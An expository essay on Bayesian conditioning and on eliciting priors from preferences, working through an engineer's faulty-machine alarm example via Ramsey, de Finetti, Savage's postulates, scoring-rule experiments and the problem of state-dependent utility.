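# Conditioning on evidence and priors elicited from preferences

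## Priors, evidence and the rule that links them

Bayesian theory, which is used in philosophy, statistics and economics, is about how a person should believe and choose when she is uncertain. Her credence in a proposition is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly she believes it. At any one time, her credences should obey the laws of probability: none is negative, those in a complete list of incompatible possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true. When she receives evidence, she should change her credences by conditioning, which philosophers also call conditionalization. This means setting her new credence in a hypothesis equal to the credence she already had in it given the evidence. Her credences before a piece of evidence are her prior and those after it are her posterior, so the same credences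 can be the posterior for Monday's evidence and the prior for Tuesday's.

The theory needs a prior, and the classic approach derives it from a person's preferences. The American statistician Leonard Savage did this in 1954, using her preferences among options he called acts. He described each act by its consequence in every possible state of the world. A person's preferences on Monday may well show what she believes on Monday, but it is much less clear whether they also determine what she should believe on Tuesday, after evidence has come in.

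### A machine and its alarm

An engineer has credence 0.4 that the machine she looks after is faulty (H). The machine has an unreliable alarm, which she thinks sounds (E) with probability 0.75 if the machine is faulty and 0.5 if it is working. Multiplication gives her credence in each of the four possible states. For example, her credence that the machine is faulty and the alarm sounds is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30.

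| | Alarm (E) | Silence (not E) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty (H) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Working (not H) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |

Letting the machine run is an act whose consequence is a ruined batch in the two states where the machine is faulty and a normal day's output in the other two. Stopping the machine for inspection is another act, and its consequence is a lost day in all four states. Buying a ticket that pays $1 if the machine is faulty and nothing otherwise is also an act. If every extra dollar is worth the same to her, she should be willing to pay up to 40 cents for that ticket, and an observer who knew this could infer her credence from that price.

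A conditional probability is a ratio of entries in the table. Her credence that the machine is faulty is P(H|E) = P(H and E)/P(E) = 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 given an alarm, and 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 given silence. If she conditions, these become her posteriors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides conditioning into two steps. First, she drops to zero her credence in every state incompatible with the evidence, so hearing the alarm removes the whole silence column. Then she scales up the remaining credences by a common factor until they add up to 1, so 0.30 and 0.30 become 0.5 and 0.5. The scaling has some appeal of its own because the alarm sounds in both remaining states, so hearing it seems to give her no reason to shift credence from one to the other.

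Before she listens, she has credence 0.6 that her credence in a fault will become 0.5, and credence 0.4 that it will become 0.25. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4, her prior. The average equals her prior because the two products, 0.30 and 0.10, are the entries in the row for a faulty machine, which add up to her prior. So a person who conditions can't expect evidence to raise or lower her credence on average. But a person's planned credences can average back to her prior even if she doesn't condition. For example, an engineer who plans to move to 0.6 after an alarm and 0.1 after silence isn't conditioning, but her average is also 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40.

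A colleague who has the same view of the alarm but a prior of 0.1 ends up at 1/7, or about 0.14, after hearing it. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, so they find no fault with either one. But once a person has her prior, the theory allows her exactly one posterior. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, notes this contrast and suggests that Bayesians tolerate it because the same sorts of argument seem to support both the freedom to choose priors and the strict rule for updating them.

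### A formula, a bet and a rule

Three claims about the 0.5 in the example are easy to confuse. One is the ratio formula, P(H|E) = P(H and E)/P(E), which connects credences that the engineer has at the same time. Some philosophers take it to define credence given E, while others take it to be a norm that links two separate states of mind, her credences and her credences on the supposition that E is true. On either view, she has not learned anything yet. Bayes' theorem, P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H)/P(E), also connects credences she has before learning anything. It follows from the ratio formula and here gives 0.75 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.5 again.

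The claim about betting concerns the present price of a bet that is cancelled if E is false. Suppose someone offers the engineer a ticket that pays $1 if the machine is faulty, with her money back if the alarm stays silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to build such a bet from two ordinary ones. With her numbers, she pays 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the machine is faulty and the alarm sounds, and 20 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if the alarm stays silent. If the alarm stays silent, she gets back the 50 cents she paid in total, and if it sounds, she has bet 50 cents on a fault. Her present credences therefore fix the present price of the cancellable bet at P(H|E), but they leave open what she should think the ticket is worth once she has heard the alarm.

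Only conditioning is about learning. Under this rule, when the engineer hears the alarm, and learns nothing else, her credence that the machine is faulty should become 0.5. Suppose it becomes 0.7 instead. Her new credences satisfy the ratio formula, as her old ones did, because she now has credence 0.7 in "H and E" and credence 1 in E, so her credence in H given E is 0.7. In the morning she would have paid 50 cents for the cancellable bet. In the afternoon, with the alarm ringing, she would pay 70 cents for a plain bet on a fault. At neither time could a bookmaker use her prices at that time to build a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee her a loss. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with first pointing this out, in 1967.

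The statistician Glenn Shafer (2021) traces the history of this confusion in *Comment*. In the eighteenth century, Abraham de Moivre calculated the probability that two events both happen by multiplying the probability of the first by that of the second "when the first shall have been consider'd as having happen'd". He used the probability of the second event in the new situation to derive the joint probability. In the mid-twentieth century, mathematicians found it more convenient to start from the joint probabilities, and they rearranged de Moivre's product into the definition of conditional probability. On Shafer's account, it became natural only around then to think of conditioning as something that a scientist does to her probabilities. The earliest instance he found dates from 1957, and "update" in this sense seems to have appeared only in the late 1970s. The change of order matters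 for the engineer because, if 0.5 is by definition a ratio of two of her morning credences, the definition alone can't oblige her to adopt it in the afternoon.

Thomas Bayes argued for the rule of conditioning in his essay of 1763. Shafer (1982), in *Bayes's Two Arguments for The Rule of Conditioning*, finds two arguments there. He thinks the first can be made rigorous with a tree that represents the step-by-step determination of events, but that the second does not survive scrutiny. Shafer reserves "Bayes's theorem" for the formula that gives the probability of a hypothesis or parameter from observations, and "Bayes's rule of conditioning" for the change in credence when someone learns something. Many writers use "Bayes' rule" for either, and economists who ask whether people follow Bayes' rule usually mean conditioning.

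### Certainty is not enough

The engineer who moves to 0.7 is certain that the alarm sounded, but she violates a condition called rigidity. Let P be the old credences and Q the new ones. In a textbook chapter titled *Probability*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey splits conditioning on E into two parts: certainty, Q(E) = 1, and rigidity, Q(H|E) = P(H|E) for every hypothesis H. Together, these are equivalent to conditioning on E. If Q(E) = 1, then Q(H) = Q(H|E), and rigidity makes this equal to P(H|E).

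Breaking the rule is sometimes reasonable, as Jeffrey shows with a bag of jelly beans. Half the green ones are lime and half are mint, so before the draw a person's credence in mint given green is 1/2. She draws a bean and sees that it is green, but she may also know that mint is twice as common as lime among beans of that particular shade. If so, she is now certain that the bean is green, yet her credence in mint is 2/3 instead of 1/2.

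The usual diagnosis is that she learned more than "green". She also saw the shade, and conditioning applies to a person's total evidence. If a reliable telegram had reported only the word "green", her odds between the shades would have stayed the same and rigidity would have held. The engineer could have a similar excuse for her 0.7 if the alarm had a harsh note that she associates with real faults.

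This defence is still in dispute. In *Fine-Grained Evidence*, Stephen Yablo (2026) argues that how a person learns that E is true can matter, and that rigidity leaves this out. In one of his cases, two people toss a coin each, and an observer learns that at least one coin landed heads. Conditioning on this gives a probability of 1/3 that both did. That is right if the observer only reads a sign that the result was not two tails. But if the observer sees the left-hand coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, while a curtain closes on the other in mid-air, the probability of two heads is 1/2.

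A defender of conditioning will answer that "the left-hand coin landed heads" is a stronger proposition than "at least one coin landed heads", and that conditioning on it gives exactly 1/2. Yablo accepts that such a redescription is nearly always available. He objects that people often find it only after they know which answer they want, so it gives them little guidance about what to believe. In the coin case the objection looks weak, since anyone could have written down the stronger proposition before the toss. It is stronger where the clue is a tone of voice or a look that the learner could not have described beforehand.

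*Correction: the sentence about the coin case in the last paragraph is garbled. It should read: "In the coin case the complaint looks weak, since anyone could have written down the stronger proposition before the toss."*

### Behaviour, plans and dispositions

The rule also comes in versions that differ in what they govern. Pettigrew separates three, each with its own conditions.

- Actual conditionalization governs what a person does. If her total evidence between two times is a proposition E that she learns with certainty, and her prior credence in E was above zero, then her later credences should be her earlier credences given E.
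- Plan conditionalization governs the updating plan that she endorses. If her total evidence will be a proposition that she learns with certainty, and it will come from a partition (a list of propositions of which exactly one is true), then for every item on the list with prior credence above zero, her plan should be to adopt her present credences given that item.
- Dispositional conditionalization has the same conditions as the plan version, but it governs the plan that she is disposed to follow, whether or not she endorses it.

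A person can satisfy one version of the rule and break another. Suppose the engineer endorses moving to 0.5 after an alarm and 0.25 after silence, but alarms unsettle her, and she would in fact jump to 0.9 if one sounded. Her plan follows the rule, but her disposition does not. If the alarm stays silent tonight and she moves to 0.25, her actual behaviour also follows the rule.

The standard arguments for conditioning apply directly to plans and dispositions, and extending them to actual behaviour takes a further step. For example, a bookmaker who wants to exploit the engineer's move to 0.7 has to know in advance that she will make it. The plan version of the argument also does not cover a person who has no plan, or explain why someone who has one should carry it out when the time comes.

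### What the arguments assume about evidence

Pettigrew lists three assumptions that these arguments share. Under Certain Evidence, the evidence is a proposition that the person learns with certainty, as when the engineer hears the alarm and has no doubt about it. Under Evidential Partition, the propositions that she might learn form a partition, here alarm and silence. Under Evidential Availability, she already had a credence in each of them, here 0.6 and 0.4. All three plausibly hold when someone steps on digital scales, checks a bank balance or asks an expert a yes-or-no question.

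David Lewis assumed that Certain Evidence, Evidential Availability and Evidential Partition hold whenever anybody learns anything. Jeffrey rejected the first two, and Bas van Fraassen, Miriam Schoenfield and Jonathan Weisberg reject the third. Cases such as a half-heard alarm or an unforeseen warning light show how these conditions can fail.

Shafer thinks that the requirement to list the possible evidence is more demanding than it looks. Three yes-or-no observations in a fixed order, for example, allow 8 complete histories and therefore 2⁸ = 256 events, but the tree of observations has only 15 points, counting the start and the 8 ends. A person is always at one of those points, so she will never condition on most of the 256 events. Bayesians commonly reply that she should condition on everything she learned, including the fact that she learned it. Shafer answers that this presupposes a model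 of her entire learning process, and that people often can't supply one.

The engineer's case meets all three assumptions. Her preferences this morning among tickets, cancellable bets and ways of running the machine can reveal the four numbers in the table, and therefore the ratio 0.5 and the 50-cent price. What else is needed for them to determine her credence this afternoon, after the alarm has sounded? Is she irrational if she moves to 0.7 instead?

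## Deriving probabilities from preferences, 1926 to 1954

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure a person's credences from her choices. He proposed that a credence is the extent to which a person is prepared to act on a belief. He had considered measuring how strongly she feels the belief instead, but rejected this because people feel practically nothing about the things they take most for granted. Physicists had measured electric currents by how far they deflected a needle, while only guessing at what a current was, and Ramsey thought belief could be measured by its effects too.

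One of Ramsey's examples is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one of the two roads is probably right. She sees someone across the fields who could tell her, and the surer she is of the road, the less far she will walk to ask. Suppose that reaching the right place is worth 10 units more to her than reaching the wrong one, and that the longest detour she would make to ask is 2 units worse for her than no detour. If p is her credence that she is on the right road, her expected gain from asking is 10 × (1 − p). At the longest detour she would make, this gain equals 2, so p is 0.8.

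This calculation assumes that the observer already knows how much the destinations are worth to her. Betting with money has a similar problem. Ramsey called it "fundamentally sound" but inexact, because an extra pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people enjoy betting and others dislike it, and the offer of a bet may change someone's opinion. He therefore measured value and belief together, using only her preferences.

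He starts from a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to her in itself, such as a coin landing heads. If she prefers outcome α to outcome β, but is indifferent between "α if heads, β if tails" and "β if heads, α if tails", her credence in heads is 1/2. The observer can use this coin to compare gaps in value. If she is indifferent between "α if heads, δ if tails" and "β if heads, γ if tails", the gap between α and β equals the gap between γ and δ. Given some further axioms, these comparisons fix a numerical scale of value on which only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. The observer can then find her credence in any proposition p. If she is indifferent between α for certain and "β if p, γ if not p", her credence in p is (α − γ)/(β − γ). For the engineer, an outcome worth 4 for certain is as good as a gamble worth 10 if the machine is faulty and 0 if it is working, so her credence in a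 fault is 4/10.

Ramsey defined a credence in p given q in the same way, using options that have the same outcome if q is false. The engineer is indifferent between two options that have the same outcome if the alarm stays silent. If it sounds, the first is worth 5, and the second is worth 10 if the machine is faulty and 0 if it is working. Her credence in a fault given an alarm is therefore 5/10. Ramsey proved from his axioms and definitions that the credence in "p and q" equals the credence in p times the credence in q given p, which is a rearrangement of the ratio formula.

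Ramsey then warned that a person's credence in p given q is not the credence he would have in p if he became certain of q, because learning q might "for psychological reasons profoundly alter his whole system of beliefs". But later in the essay he wrote that, after observing a fact, a person's credence in q obviously "should" equal his earlier credence in q given that fact, and Ramsey called such a change consistent. He derived the product law from his axioms but did not derive this rule for change. In 1929, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a short postscript to the essay, he stopped treating credences as part of a psychological theory and treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on acting to maximise expected utility.

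### De Finetti's prices

Ramsey died in 1930, and his essay came out the following year. By then the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had independently reached similar conclusions. According to *The subjective theory*, he had written a complete account by April 1928 and was the first to publish, in 1930.

De Finetti's method is simpler because he works with money throughout. A person's probability for an event is the price at which she is equally ready to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Her prices are coherent if nobody can use them to make a Dutch book against her. He defines conditional probability in the same way, using a cancellable bet. Baratgin explains in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* that de Finetti counted such a bet as won, lost or called off.

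The ratio formula follows from coherence. Let q be the engineer's price for a ticket that pays $1 if the machine is faulty, with a refund if the alarm stays silent. She could get the same payments from two ordinary tickets, one that pays $1 if the machine is faulty and the alarm sounds, and one that pays q dollars if the alarm is silent. At her prices these cost 0.30 and 0.4q dollars, so coherence requires q = 0.30 + 0.4q, and therefore q = 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. In general, q = P(H and E) + q × (1 − P(E)), so q = P(H and E)/P(E).

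Suppose she quotes 60 cents for the cancellable ticket instead. A bookmaker sells it to her at that price, then buys from her the ticket on "faulty and alarm" for 30 cents and a ticket that pays 60 cents after silence for 24 cents. Whatever happens, the payments on the tickets cancel, and she has lost 6 cents. All three sales happen in the morning, before the alarm can sound.

### Savage's acts and the sure-thing principle

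De Finetti's prices measure credence accurately only if each extra dollar is worth the same to the bettor. Savage (1954), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, removed that assumption and carried out for acts in general what Ramsey had sketched. In his example, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and a cook must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook's possible acts are to break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The states are "good" and "rotten", and the consequences include a six-egg omelette, a five-egg omelette with a saucer to wash, and no omelette.

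Savage included later decisions in the acts. If the cook might have to find another breakfast, "break the egg into the bowl" becomes several acts, such as "break the egg into the bowl and have toast if that ruins the omelette". His theory treats a whole chain of decisions as one choice of a plan, so its acts and decisions are timeless.

Savage's postulate P1 is that a person's preferences put all acts in a simple order. For any two acts, she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and if she prefers neither f to g nor g to h, she doesn't prefer f to h. Savage mainly meant his postulates as a standard for a person to check her own decisions against, as she might check her beliefs for contradictions. He said that when he found he had ranked three acts in a circle, he felt much as he did when he found contradictions among his beliefs.

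Savage introduced P2 through a businessman who is deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy. Savage called this the sure-thing principle and knew of hardly any other principle of decision that people accept so readily. But he could not use it as a postulate in this form, because the phrase "if he knew" refers to knowledge. Savage had not defined knowledge and needed a condition on preferences alone.

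P2 is that condition, and it applies to any event B and any four acts f, g, f′ and g′. Suppose that outside B, f has the same consequences as g, and f′ has the same consequences as g′. Suppose also that inside B, f has the same consequences as f′, and g has the same consequences as g′. Then, if the person does not prefer f to g, she does not prefer f′ to g′. In the engineer's case, B is the event that the alarm sounds.

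| Act | Faulty, alarm | Working, alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $45 | $45 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $45 | $45 | $100 |

Acts f and g differ only if the alarm sounds. Acts f′ and g′ are the same as f and g, except that f′ and g′ both pay $100 if the alarm stays silent. If the engineer prefers f to g, she has to prefer f′ to g′. Many people's choices violate this requirement when they know some of the chances and not others, although it sounds harmless.

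### Preference given an event

Savage used P2 to define preference between acts given an event. Suppose the engineer wants to compare acts f and g given an alarm, but they have different consequences after silence. She changes those consequences so that both acts have the same ones. If she prefers the changed f to the changed g, she prefers f to g given an alarm. P2 guarantees that her preference doesn't depend on which common consequences she chooses, so it is the same with $0 after silence as with $100.

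Savage connected this definition with a decision that the engineer will make after learning whether the alarm sounds. Described without reference to time, the decision is a choice among four plans. She can take f in either case, g in either case, f after an alarm and g after silence, or g after an alarm and f after silence. He showed that at least one of her best plans includes g after an alarm if and only if she doesn't prefer f to g given an alarm. So her preferences given an event determine which plan she now prefers for that event.

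He also called an event null if the person is indifferent between all acts given that event, which means that she treats it as virtually impossible. The other postulates are:

- P3: given any event that isn't null, she prefers one consequence to another exactly when she prefers it outright. Savage considered someone who would rather buy a bathing suit than a tennis racket for a picnic, but would reverse this if he learned that there would be no water. He answered that owning the suit is not a consequence, and that the real consequences are such things as a swim with friends. P3 is part of what the assumption of state-independent utility involves.
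- P4: if she would rather stake one prize on A than on B, she would rather stake any other prize on A too.
- P5: she is not indifferent between all consequences.
- P6: if she prefers one act to another, she can divide the states into a finite list of events, each so small that changing either act on any one of them, to any given consequence, would not reverse or remove her preference.
- P7: if she doesn't prefer f to any of the consequences that g might have given an event, she doesn't prefer f to g given that event, and the same holds with the preferences reversed.

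### How choices between bets give a number

Savage finds out which of two events a person thinks more probable by offering her a choice of bets. In his example, a man is holding a brown egg and a white egg, and an observer promises him a dollar if he picks a good one. The observer will also replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so the man has no other stake in the result. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good. In general, a person considers B more probable than A if she prefers a prize that she gets if B happens to the same prize for A. Savage's postulate P5 ensures that some prize is worth having, and P4 ensures that its size doesn't matter.

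Savage proved from P1 to P5 that this relation behaves as a comparison of probabilities should. It ranks all events, with none below the impossible event. If B is at least as probable as A, and D is incompatible with both, then "B or D" is at least as probable as "A or D". The last property follows from P2, because D adds the same prize to both bets.

These properties alone don't guarantee that a probability measure fits the ranking, as Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 with counterexamples on a finite set of states. Adding P6 does guarantee it, because P6 supplies arbitrarily small events to measure with. The engineer could use a coin she thinks is fair. Ten tosses give 1,024 equally probable sequences. If she would rather bet on a fault than on any 409 of them, but would rather bet on any 410 than on a fault, her credence in a fault lies between 409/1,024 and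 410/1,024, or about 0.399 and 0.400. With twenty tosses, she can locate it to within a millionth. Savage didn't have to assume a fair coin, because P6 lets her divide the states into as many equally probable events as she likes. He proved that exactly one probability measure agrees with her ranking of events.

The postulates also give her a utility for each consequence, on a scale that is unique once its zero and unit are fixed. She prefers the act with the higher expected utility, the average of the utilities of its consequences weighted by their probabilities. P1 to P6 are enough for acts with finitely many consequences, and P7 extends the result to the rest. Savage at first left open whether utility could be unbounded, but noted in the 1972 edition that he and Peter Fishburn had since found, to his surprise, that the postulates rule this out.

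### From conditional preference to conditional probability

Savage derives the ratio formula in a few lines. He says that, given D, B is at least as probable as A if the person, given D, doesn't prefer the bet on A to the bet on B. By the definition of preference given an event, she compares the two bets after changing them to pay the same if D doesn't happen. If both lose in that case, one pays when A and D both happen, and the other when B and D both happen. So, given D, B is at least as probable as A exactly when "B and D" is at least as probable as "A and D".

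This new ranking has all the properties of the old one, so exactly one probability measure fits it, which Savage calls P(·|D). As B varies, the ratio P(B and D)/P(D) is never negative, is additive and equals 1 when B is certain, so it is also a probability measure. It gives the same ranking, since dividing by P(D) leaves the order of events unchanged. Only one measure fits that ranking, so P(B|D) = P(B and D)/P(D). For the engineer, with D as the alarm, a prize for "faulty and alarm" is as good as the same prize for "working and alarm", because her credence in each is 0.30. Given an alarm, "faulty" and "working" therefore each have probability 0.5.

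The engineer makes every comparison in this proof before any evidence arrives. Immediately after the proof, Savage wrote that P(C|B) "can be regarded as" the probability that the person would assign to C after observing B, and that it expresses learning from experience in his theory. This is an interpretation, not a further theorem. Suppose the engineer's probability moves to 0.7 after the alarm. Her preferences this morning satisfied P1 to P7, and her preferences this afternoon can too, with a different probability measure. No postulate relates one person's rankings at different times, so none can require them to agree.

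A defender of Savage could reply that the engineer has no second ranking, because she has already chosen a plan that covers the alarm. But Savage thought it "utterly ridiculous" to plan a whole life, and said that even planning a picnic in full is beyond human power. In practice, he argued, people apply the theory to small, isolated problems. If the engineer faces a new problem after the alarm, she has a new ranking of acts. To get from the morning's 0.5 to the afternoon's credence, she must also assume that her preferences after an alarm should match the preferences she had in the morning given an alarm.

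### Repeated alarms

If the engineer accepts the interpretation, repeated evidence will almost certainly lead her to the truth. Savage's argument uses odds, the ratio of one credence to another. Her prior odds on a fault are 0.4/0.6, or 2 to 3. An alarm is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as probable if the machine is faulty as if it is working, so it multiplies her odds by 1.5. Silence multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. One alarm therefore takes her to even odds, a credence of 0.5, as before.

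Suppose she can test the machine many times and that, given its true condition, each result is independent of the others. If the machine is faulty, about 75 of 100 tests will sound the alarm. Exactly 75 alarms multiply her odds by 1.5⁷⁵ × 0.5²⁵, or about 480,000, which brings them to about 320,000 to 1 in favour of a fault. Her colleague with a prior of 0.1 ends up at about 53,000 to 1. If the machine is working and 50 of the 100 tests sound the alarm, her odds are about 2.6 million to 1 against a fault.

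The general proof takes logarithms to turn the product into a sum of independent terms. If the machine is faulty, each test adds about 0.13 on average to the logarithm of the engineer's odds, so by the law of large numbers the sum will very probably exceed any fixed number after enough tests. Savage shows that this average is always positive when the hypothesis is true, unless the tests have the same distribution under both hypotheses. He also requires the true hypothesis to have a prior above zero, since odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied. The engineer can therefore be almost certain, before she begins, that enough tests will bring her credence in the true hypothesis close to 1.

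The independence assumption is demanding. If a stuck sensor sounds the alarm every time, the second alarm adds no evidence, and odds of 320,000 to 1 are far too extreme. The theorem also concerns the conditional credences she holds before the first test. It describes her later opinions only if she conditions on the results.

### Eliciting a prior

Deriving a prior from preferences requires learning what the preferences are. Savage distinguished observing what a person does, asking how probable she finds something, and asking what she would do in a given situation. He thought the last was just right for someone who wants to check her own decisions. Observing a real choice shows only which option the person likes best. If a hot man prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer, he takes the swim, and the observer doesn't learn how he ranks the other two. The statistician W. Allen Wallis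 suggested to Savage that the man rank all three, and that the observer then draw two at random and give him whichever he ranked higher. Experimenters now often pay for a random selection of a participant's answers on the same principle.

The observer can try to measure the engineer's credence by asking her for a fair price. He gives her a ticket that pays $100 if the machine is faulty and asks for the lowest price at which she would sell it. He then draws a price at random and buys the ticket at that price if it is at least as high as hers. She should answer truthfully, because misstating her price can only make her miss a sale she would have liked or commit her to one she would regret. If her credence is 0.4 and every dollar is worth the same to her, she asks for $40. But her price also reflects any aversion to risk. If the value of money to her grows as its square root, so that $100 is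 worth 10 to her, the ticket is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. That is the value of $16, so she asks for $16 and the observer wrongly infers a credence of 0.16.

**Matching to a known chance.** The observer asks an engineer for the chance x at which she would value a lottery that pays $100 with chance x as much as a bet that pays $100 if the machine is faulty. He then draws a chance r at random. If r is above x, she gets the lottery with chance r, and otherwise she gets the bet. If her credence in a fault is 0.4, her best answer is 0.4. If she answered 0.5 and r were 0.45, she would get the bet although she would prefer the lottery. If she answered 0.3 and r were 0.35, she would get the lottery although she would prefer the bet. Risk aversion makes no difference, since both options have the same two outcomes, but someone who dislikes unknown chances would state too low a number.

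**The quadratic scoring rule.** She reports a number q and receives 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the machine is faulty and 1 − q² dollars if it is working. With credence p in a fault, her expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. So she gets the highest expected payment by reporting truthfully. If she is averse to risk, she will move her report towards q = 0.5, where she receives 75 cents in either case. With the square-root values used above, her best report is about 0.74 for a credence of 0.8, and about 0.42 for a credence of 0.4.

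Even small shifts like these can mislead an observer about conditional probability. The engineer's credence is 0.30 in "faulty and alarm" and 0.60 in an alarm. If she is averse to risk in this way, she reports about 0.35 and 0.58 under the quadratic rule. The observer divides the first report by the second and concludes that her credence in a fault given an alarm is 0.60. If she then hears the alarm and correctly conditions to 0.5, he will think she has made a mistake.

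### Paying in chances

Matching to a known chance avoids the effect of risk aversion because the reward is a chance of winning a fixed prize, and the quadratic rule can be changed to work the same way. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) let a person's report q determine her chance of winning the prize instead of the amount of money she receives. She wins with chance 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. With only two possible outcomes, anyone who maximises expected utility wants the highest overall chance of the better one, however much she dislikes risk, so the proof above applies to her chance of winning. In their experiments and other early ones, reports were closer to the true probabilities than under the quadratic rule, and many economists adopted the method.

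Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people report truthfully under it. They told students the chances that a red or a blue urn would be randomly selected, such as 8 in 10 for red, and asked how likely the red urn was. The prize was $8. Because the students had been told the chances, the experimenters knew what a truthful report would be. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows the overall chance of winning for someone whose credence in red is 0.8.

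| Report for red | Chance of $8 if red | Chance of $8 if blue | Overall chance at credence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, but raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue from 36% to 51%. This may attract someone who wants to hedge or who finds it hard to combine the two chances. When the students saw the numbers, many gave false reports, biased towards the centre. In the earlier version of the paper, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), the error rate was over 40%, and only 15% of participants reported truthfully throughout.

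To find the cause, Danz and colleagues varied what students knew about the payments. With a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning, students made fewer false reports and the pull to the centre disappeared, although errors remained frequent. When students saw no numbers, false reports were substantially rarer and had no systematic bias. Another group learned about the payments only from feedback after each round. These students began with as few false reports as the group that saw no numbers and ended with as many as the group that saw them from the start. The experimenters also dropped the question about belief and asked students to choose a pair of chances from the list. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance, so the students had understood the question about the urns but were misled by the payments.

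The bias can change what researchers conclude. In an earlier experiment, men entered competitions more often than women, partly because they were more overconfident. Danz and colleagues found the same difference in confidence when they repeated the experiment without showing the payment numbers, but when they showed the numbers, the reports moved towards the centre and the difference disappeared.

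Later work suggests that simple questions may do as well as elaborate payments. Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon compared the binarized rule, matching to a known chance and plain unpaid questions with online participants. According to a summary of their study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the methods that reward truth in theory did not always give better data. In these experiments, participants reported chances they had been told. The engineer's credence in a fault can't be checked against such a figure, so an observer who sees her report 0.42 can't tell from that alone whether she believes 0.42 or is hedging.

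## Whether the elicited prior is the person's belief, from 1971

An observer may misjudge the engineer's credence if her answers are hedged or mistaken. Suppose instead that she compares, without hedging or error, every pair of acts he can think of, and that all her preferences satisfy Savage's postulates. Savage's method then gives her exactly one prior, but only if a consequence is worth the same to her in every state. This assumption, called state-independent utility, does not follow from the postulates, and no choice among acts can test it.

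Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in a 1971 letter, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. In the version of his example that decision theorists now use, Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. An observer offers Mr Smith bets on the operation to find out how likely he thinks each outcome is. But his life would be quite different without his wife, and money might then be worth more or less to him.

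In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2017), the philosopher Jean Baccelli considers four ways Mr Smith might react to his wife's death. Suppose he thinks the operation is equally likely to succeed or fail, and that as a widower he would be more cautious, so that the value of money to him would grow only as its square root. He can bet on the operation failing, or on an event that can happen only if it succeeds and that he gives a 1 in 10 chance. With a prize of $100, the unlikely event is the better bet (0.1 × 100 = 10, against 0.5 × 10 = 5). With a prize of $9, failure is the better bet (0.5 × 3 = 1.5, against 0.1 × 9 = 0.9). This violates P4, which requires that the size of the prize not affect which event he prefers to bet on. If he would instead become an ascetic who would rather have no money, he violates P3. In both cases, the violation at least warns the observer that his bets may not reveal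 his beliefs.

The other two reactions violate none of the postulates. If nothing would matter to Mr Smith after his wife's death, he sees no point in betting on it, and Savage's method gives her death a probability of zero, although he thinks it has a probability of 1/2. If he would enjoy money half as much after her death, the method gives her survival a probability of 2/3.

Savage replied, as he had about the bathing suit, that the example misdescribes the consequences. Mr Smith receives "$50 and the operation has failed", not simply "$50". Baccelli objects that Savage's theory would then require Mr Smith to rank impossible acts, such as one that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. The redescription would also explain away every case in which the value of money depends on the state, and insurance economists study such cases routinely. Savage admitted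 to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas 2025, *Belief identification by proxy*).

### Two priors for the same choices

The economist Edi Karni made the objection precise in a long series of papers. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*, starts with a prior π and a utility u that fit a person's preferences. He picks any positive factor γ(s) for each state s and defines a new prior and a new utility:

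π̂(s) = π(s)γ(s)/E(γ) and û(c, s) = u(c)/γ(s),

where E(γ) is the average of the factors under the old prior. Expected utility multiplies the two in each state, so γ(s) cancels and the only effect is to divide the expected utility of every act by E(γ). The ranking of acts stays the same.

For the engineer, let the factor be 2 in the states where the machine is faulty and 1 where it is working. The average factor is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, so the new prior for a fault is 0.8/1.4 = 4/7, or about 0.57. A dollar is now worth half as much to her if the machine is faulty as it is if the machine is working. This could well be true, for example if a fault would keep her at the plant all month with no time to spend the money.

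| | Original pair | Rescaled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Value of $1 if faulty, if working | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| Prior for a fault | 2/5 | 4/7 |
| Chance of an alarm if faulty, if working | 3/4, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/2 |
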